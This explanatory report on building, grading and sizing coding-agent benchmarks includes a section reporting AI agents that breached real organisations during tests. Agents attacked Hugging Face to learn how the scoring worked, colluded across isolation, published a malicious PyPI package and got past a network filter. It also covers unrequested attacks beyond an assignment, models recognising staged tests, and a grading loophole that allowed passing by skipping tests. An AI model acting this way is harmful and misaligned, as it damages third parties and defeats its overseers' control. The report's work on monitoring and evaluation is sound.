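Mined tasks need less writing because developers have already done the work, but someone still has to get the old code running. Language models can now do much of that setup. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that builds a benchmark from a written specification. A researcher might ask for real bugs from popular Java projects, each with a test that exposes the bug. One model turns vague words like "popular" into rules, such as at least 100 stars on GitHub, and writes a construction plan. Some agents then search for suitable bugs while others build the tasks, and the system reruns the builders' scripts in a fresh container after each stage.

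The system built 198 tasks of four kinds. For 108 of them, a stage that had worked for the building agent failed at least once in a fresh container. In 82 of the 170 failures, the build relied on something left over in the agent's container. For example, an agent might install a missing package by hand and forget to add it to the setup script. The system sent the failures back to the agents to fix. Without this check, many of the tasks would have failed on other machines.

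Finding and building a task took an average of 36 minutes and $0.79 in model charges, or about $156 for all 198 tasks. Bouzenia and Pradel checked every task against its source, the specification and the expected result, and 180 (91%) met all the criteria. When they gave Codex the same specifications, only 10 of the 200 tasks it delivered met all the criteria.

The $0.79 doesn't include finding the 18 faulty tasks. Having people review all 198 at the $100 per task cited in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* would cost about $19,800, more than 100 times as much as building them. Some of the faults are easy to miss. Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 tasks by hand and found two in which the agent had written its own problem description instead of using the original issue. In six others, the command that gives the overall verdict missed special cases. For instance, it accepted a patch that marked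 the failing test as "skipped", so an agent could have passed by cheating.

Finished tasks need upkeep too. Existing repair tools and agents could not use seven of the 196 agent-built tasks that passed the final packaging checks, in some cases because outside software had changed since the tasks were built.

Builders also have to replace tasks that have become too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its expanded task suite as nearly saturated, so METR needed longer tasks to measure stronger models. Builders must design each one and time skilled people doing it, and a 16-hour task takes two working days for every person who attempts it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* predicts that this work will become exponentially harder while the results become less valid, partly because most jobs that take people 16 hours or more are not self-contained.

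### Running and grading them

Early agents spent an average of 11 hours on each FrontierSWE task. At that rate, five attempts at one task take 55 hours, and a tester has to pay for them again with every new model. Automatic grading keeps the other costs down, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that the need for quick, repeatable grading limits benchmarks to "clean" tasks with a definite end. It suggests giving up some rigour and trying AI on jobs that people regularly do.

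*Benchmarking real work* proposes a way to make such jobs repeatable. The post calls a task "fuzzy" if its goal is unclear or its result is hard to check. It argues that benchmarks contain too few fuzzy tasks and therefore overestimate models, which do best when they can measure their own progress. The proposal is to have engineers create test tasks as they work:

1. Before starting a job, the engineer saves a copy of the code and writes down roughly what she wants to achieve.
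2. She does the job and saves her solution.
3. A language model expands her note into full instructions and writes criteria for grading, which she can check.
4. An agent attempts the job from the saved starting point.
5. A language model applies the criteria, or the engineer judges whether the agent's work could replace her own.

According to the post, because the engineer has just done the job, she should be able to grade an attempt in less than 5% of the time the task took to make, or under half an hour for a ten-hour task. The post's rough target, credited to METR's Thomas Kwa, is for all the grading over a task's lifetime to cost about as much as having a person do the task once. At 5% per grade, that allows about 20 grades.

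The post says its author and colleagues have been experimenting with the method, but it reports no results. The third step turns a rough intention into detailed instructions, much as Scale AI did for SWE-Bench Pro, so it could remove some of the fuzziness the method is meant to capture. The post concedes that writing a strategy document or doing exploratory research may still be too hard to grade. It suggests making such work part of a larger job with a clear goal, so that an agent that sets poor priorities fails the whole job.

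Many companies don't build benchmarks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents that were in regular use or on trial, in fields from finance to technology. 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks, partly because few suitable ones existed and new ones were hard to create. These teams compared versions on live users or asked experts for feedback, and 74% of the agents depended mainly on human evaluation. The percentages are rough because the data come from 2025 and the respondents probably skew towards the researchers' professional networks.

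### How many tasks are enough?

When each task is expensive, a benchmark tends to have few of them, and chance then has a larger effect on the score. Suppose an agent passes a share p of n tasks chosen at random from a much larger supply. The standard error, which measures how much the pass rate would typically vary with a different choice of tasks, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a pass rate of 60% on DeepSWE's 113 tasks, the standard error is √(0.24 / 113) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, so the margin is about ±9 points. With 500 tasks, as in SWE-bench Verified, it is about ±4, and with 34 tasks it is about ±16.

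Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. An agent that passed 60% of FrontierCode's 150 tasks would have a margin of about ±8 percentage points. Reducing it to ±4 would take another 450 tasks, and at 40 hours each, maintainers would spend 18,000 hours on them.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. An agent that knows Django well may pass many Django tasks for the same reason, so each additional one provides less new information. If a benchmark has an average of m tasks per project, and results within a project have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent tasks it is worth is roughly

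n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

SWE-bench Verified has about 42 tasks per project. Even a correlation of 0.05 between results on tasks from the same project would make its 500 tasks only as informative as about 165 independent ones, and would widen the margin of error from ±4 points to more than ±7. Bouzenia and Pradel's Java bugs have less of this problem because they average 1.6 per project, compared with 49 in Defects4J, an older benchmark of Java bugs.

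#### Comparing two models

The margin of error for the difference between two models' scores is wider than the margin for either score, unless the tester compares the models task by task. Suppose model A passes 68 of 113 tasks and model B passes 61, a difference of about 6 percentage points. If the models had attempted different sets of tasks, the margin for that difference would be about ±13 points. If they attempted the same tasks, and only A passed 15 of them and only B passed 8, a paired comparison reduces the margin to about ±8 points. A's lead could still be due to chance, but the paired comparison gives a more precise estimate and requires no extra test runs. *Coding Agents Have Converged* used this method for leaderboard entries, and Jarmak (2026) recommends it in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*.

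#### Repeated runs and faulty machines

An agent can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Let v be the part of p(1 − p) that comes from differences between tasks, w the part that comes from differences between runs of the same task, and k the number of runs per task. Then

SE = √(v / n + w / (nk))

Suppose v is 0.18 and w is 0.06. On 113 tasks, one run per task gives a margin of ±9.0 points, four runs give ±8.1, and an unlimited number would give ±7.8. Running each task four times quadruples the computing bill but reduces the margin by less than a tenth, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

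Published margins of error don't always include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In June, DeepSWE's leaderboard gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 70% ± 4 points, based on four runs per task. The simple formula gives about ±8 points for 113 tasks, so the leaderboard's margin probably leaves out most of that uncertainty. The smaller margin is fine for describing results on those 113 tasks, but too small for predicting results on other work.

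Faulty infrastructure causes errors that extra runs can't average out. Epoch AI leaves out 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that don't work reliably on its machines. Counting them all as failures instead could lower the same agent's score by up to 3.2 percentage points.

Small samples can also create apparent trends. Understanding AI notes that an apparent acceleration in METR's time horizons in recent months could be a statistical artefact, and that harder tasks would allow more precise measurements.

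### When a test reaches real systems

Testing an agent on the open internet removes the protection of a disposable container. Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) warned that such a test could cause harm and expose the agent to malicious people. They proposed a monitor that checks the agent's actions, stops an unsafe test, and ranks suspicious behaviour for people to review.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to have attacked the company mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

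Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, one model published a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which Python developers install software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

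These tests show that testers can be wrong about whether an environment is sealed. Coding tests often give agents internet access so that they can install packages, and a capable agent could use the same access to reach other people's systems. But these were tests of hacking, so they don't show that an agent asked to fix a rounding bug is likely to attack anyone.

Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent in a training run got past a network filter. This pause also covered evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. A safety failure during testing can therefore delay the tests meant to make models safer.

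Testers have also worked on better monitoring. METR's *Notes* summarise a September 2026 post about a monitor that examines each action an agent takes and can block it. The post sets out what would have to be true for the monitor to work, the evidence for each claim, and the gaps that remain. In October, METR's *Updates* reported that one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

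### What synthetic tasks do better

A researcher who invents a task controls what it contains and can change one thing at a time. This doesn't always require an invented codebase, since ImpossibleBench did it by altering real tasks. But a real project has only one size and history, and few tasks mined from real projects will differ in exactly the way a researcher needs.

*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generates whole programs with security holes for agents to find and repair. Its settings control the size of the program and the number of connected parts, holes and ways to attack each hole. A tester could make similar programs of 1,000 and 5,000 lines with the same number of holes, then see whether agents miss more in the larger one.

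The builders also know the answer in advance. Five AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna, research a type of weakness, design a program, plan the tests, write the code and review it. They produce a secure version and a vulnerable one, and a hidden program grades each version out of 100. The system accepts a task only if

- the vulnerable version passes the tests of its ordinary functions and scores between 15 and 75
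- the secure version scores exactly 100
- altered copies of the secure version, each with a deliberate security fault, score no more than 80

The third check looks for weak tests before any agent attempts the task. SWE-bench had no comparable check for wrong patches. Even with this check, security experts judged 8 of 100 test-passing SecProbe patches incomplete, so knowing where the vulnerabilities are doesn't guarantee tests that catch every poor repair.

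#### Generating the most useful task

Synthetic tasks can be renewed as often as needed. SWE-at-Scale uses this to produce a large supply of bugs, while SecProbe uses it to produce the tasks that will reveal the most about the agents being compared. An agent that passes 95% of easy tasks will probably pass the next easy one, so running it adds little information. SecProbe estimates the chance that an agent succeeds with

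p = σ(α(θ − β))

Here θ is the agent's ability, β is the task's difficulty, and α shows how sharply the task distinguishes agents just above that level from those just below it. The function σ is the one in METR's time-horizon formula, so p is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty. The information that the task gives about the agent's ability is

information = α²p(1 − p)

If α is 1, a task the agent has a 50% chance of passing gives 0.25 units of information, and one it has a 95% chance of passing gives 0.0475. The tester would need about five of the easy tasks to learn as much as from one well-matched task.

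SecProbe started with 150 varied tasks. After each round, it looked for a level of ability that many agents were close to but few existing tasks measured well. It then chose a task of suitable difficulty, or generated one if none existed. It reached its target precision with 244 tasks, compared with 328 when the new tasks were random. Generating all the new tasks at once required 346, so SecProbe needed 29.5% fewer tasks than that method. With nine models in two harnesses and a limit of two hours per attempt, those 102 fewer tasks save up to 3,672 hours of running time.

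Luo and colleagues also tried the method on three models that weren't used to build or calibrate the tasks. Choosing tasks adaptively from the finished pool took 140 tasks to reach the desired accuracy, compared with 181 when choosing at random. They measured accuracy against each model's result on all 353 tasks, so this shows that a short test can stand in for the long one, but not that either predicts how well an agent would secure a real product.

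#### How representative are the generated programs?

GLM-5.3 had the highest pass rate on SecProbe, 28.33%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 26.06% in the same harness. Each task contains three to seven security holes, and an agent passes only if it meets every requirement, so these rates are not estimates of the share of real security holes that the agents would repair. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 76.43 out of 100, although GLM-5.3 passed more tasks.

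The programs are also small, with a median of 1,009 lines in 28 files, whereas the average SWE-bench codebase has 438,000 lines. Experts rated the programs' realism 4.1 out of 5 on average, which is good but the lowest score among the six qualities they rated. Luo and colleagues conclude that the programs resemble real software "in structure". The programs still lack the unwritten decisions behind an old codebase.

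The mix of weaknesses is also artificial. SecProbe's 353 tasks cover 151 types of weakness, with no more than eight tasks per type. This spread helps show which types an agent handles badly, but developers probably make some of these mistakes far more often than others. One model wrote all the tasks, so they may also share patterns that real projects don't have.

#### Long tasks and staged dangers

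Synthetic tasks can be long and still have a clear answer. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, in which an agent recreates a complex program in another programming language without seeing the source code. The original program gives the right output for any input, so nobody has to write a rubric. METR reports that agents can now complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. But the agent can use the original's behaviour to check its own progress, and *Benchmarking real work* predicts that models will do unusually well when they can do this. Success at MirrorCode is therefore weak evidence that an agent could complete an equally long job with an unclear goal.

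Simulated environments also let testers study dangerous behavior without putting anyone at risk. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

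The drawback is that models may realise the task is staged. A METR study from November 2026 used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. METR reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings look fake or the task looks like a trap. A high rate of misconduct in such a test still shows that the model is capable of it.

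### Choosing tasks for a purpose

The table lists suggested tasks for four common purposes. A team may need more than one kind of task. For instance, a company whose agent keeps failing on the company's own issues could use matched synthetic tasks to find out why.

| Purpose | Suitable tasks | Why | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | A large set of multi-step tasks, whether mined, authored or synthetic, run in the same harness | Tasks don't have to come from real work to rank agents well, and a large set reduces sampling error | Small differences may be due to chance, even when the tester compares models task by task |
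| Forecasting usefulness to developers | Recent jobs from the developers' own codebase, with people grading at least some of the results | They include the project's standards, unclear requests and usual mix of work | Grading is expensive, and a small set gives a wide margin of error |
| Finding rare misconduct | Synthetic dangers in a sealed copy of a realistic codebase, alongside monitoring of real use | Ordinary work seldom gives an agent the opportunity, and a sealed copy limits the damage | The agent may recognise the test, and its rate of misconduct there may not match the rate at work |
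| Diagnosing a fault | Matched synthetic tasks, or real tasks altered in one respect | A difference in results then has one likely cause | The cause may matter less, or more, in a large old codebase |
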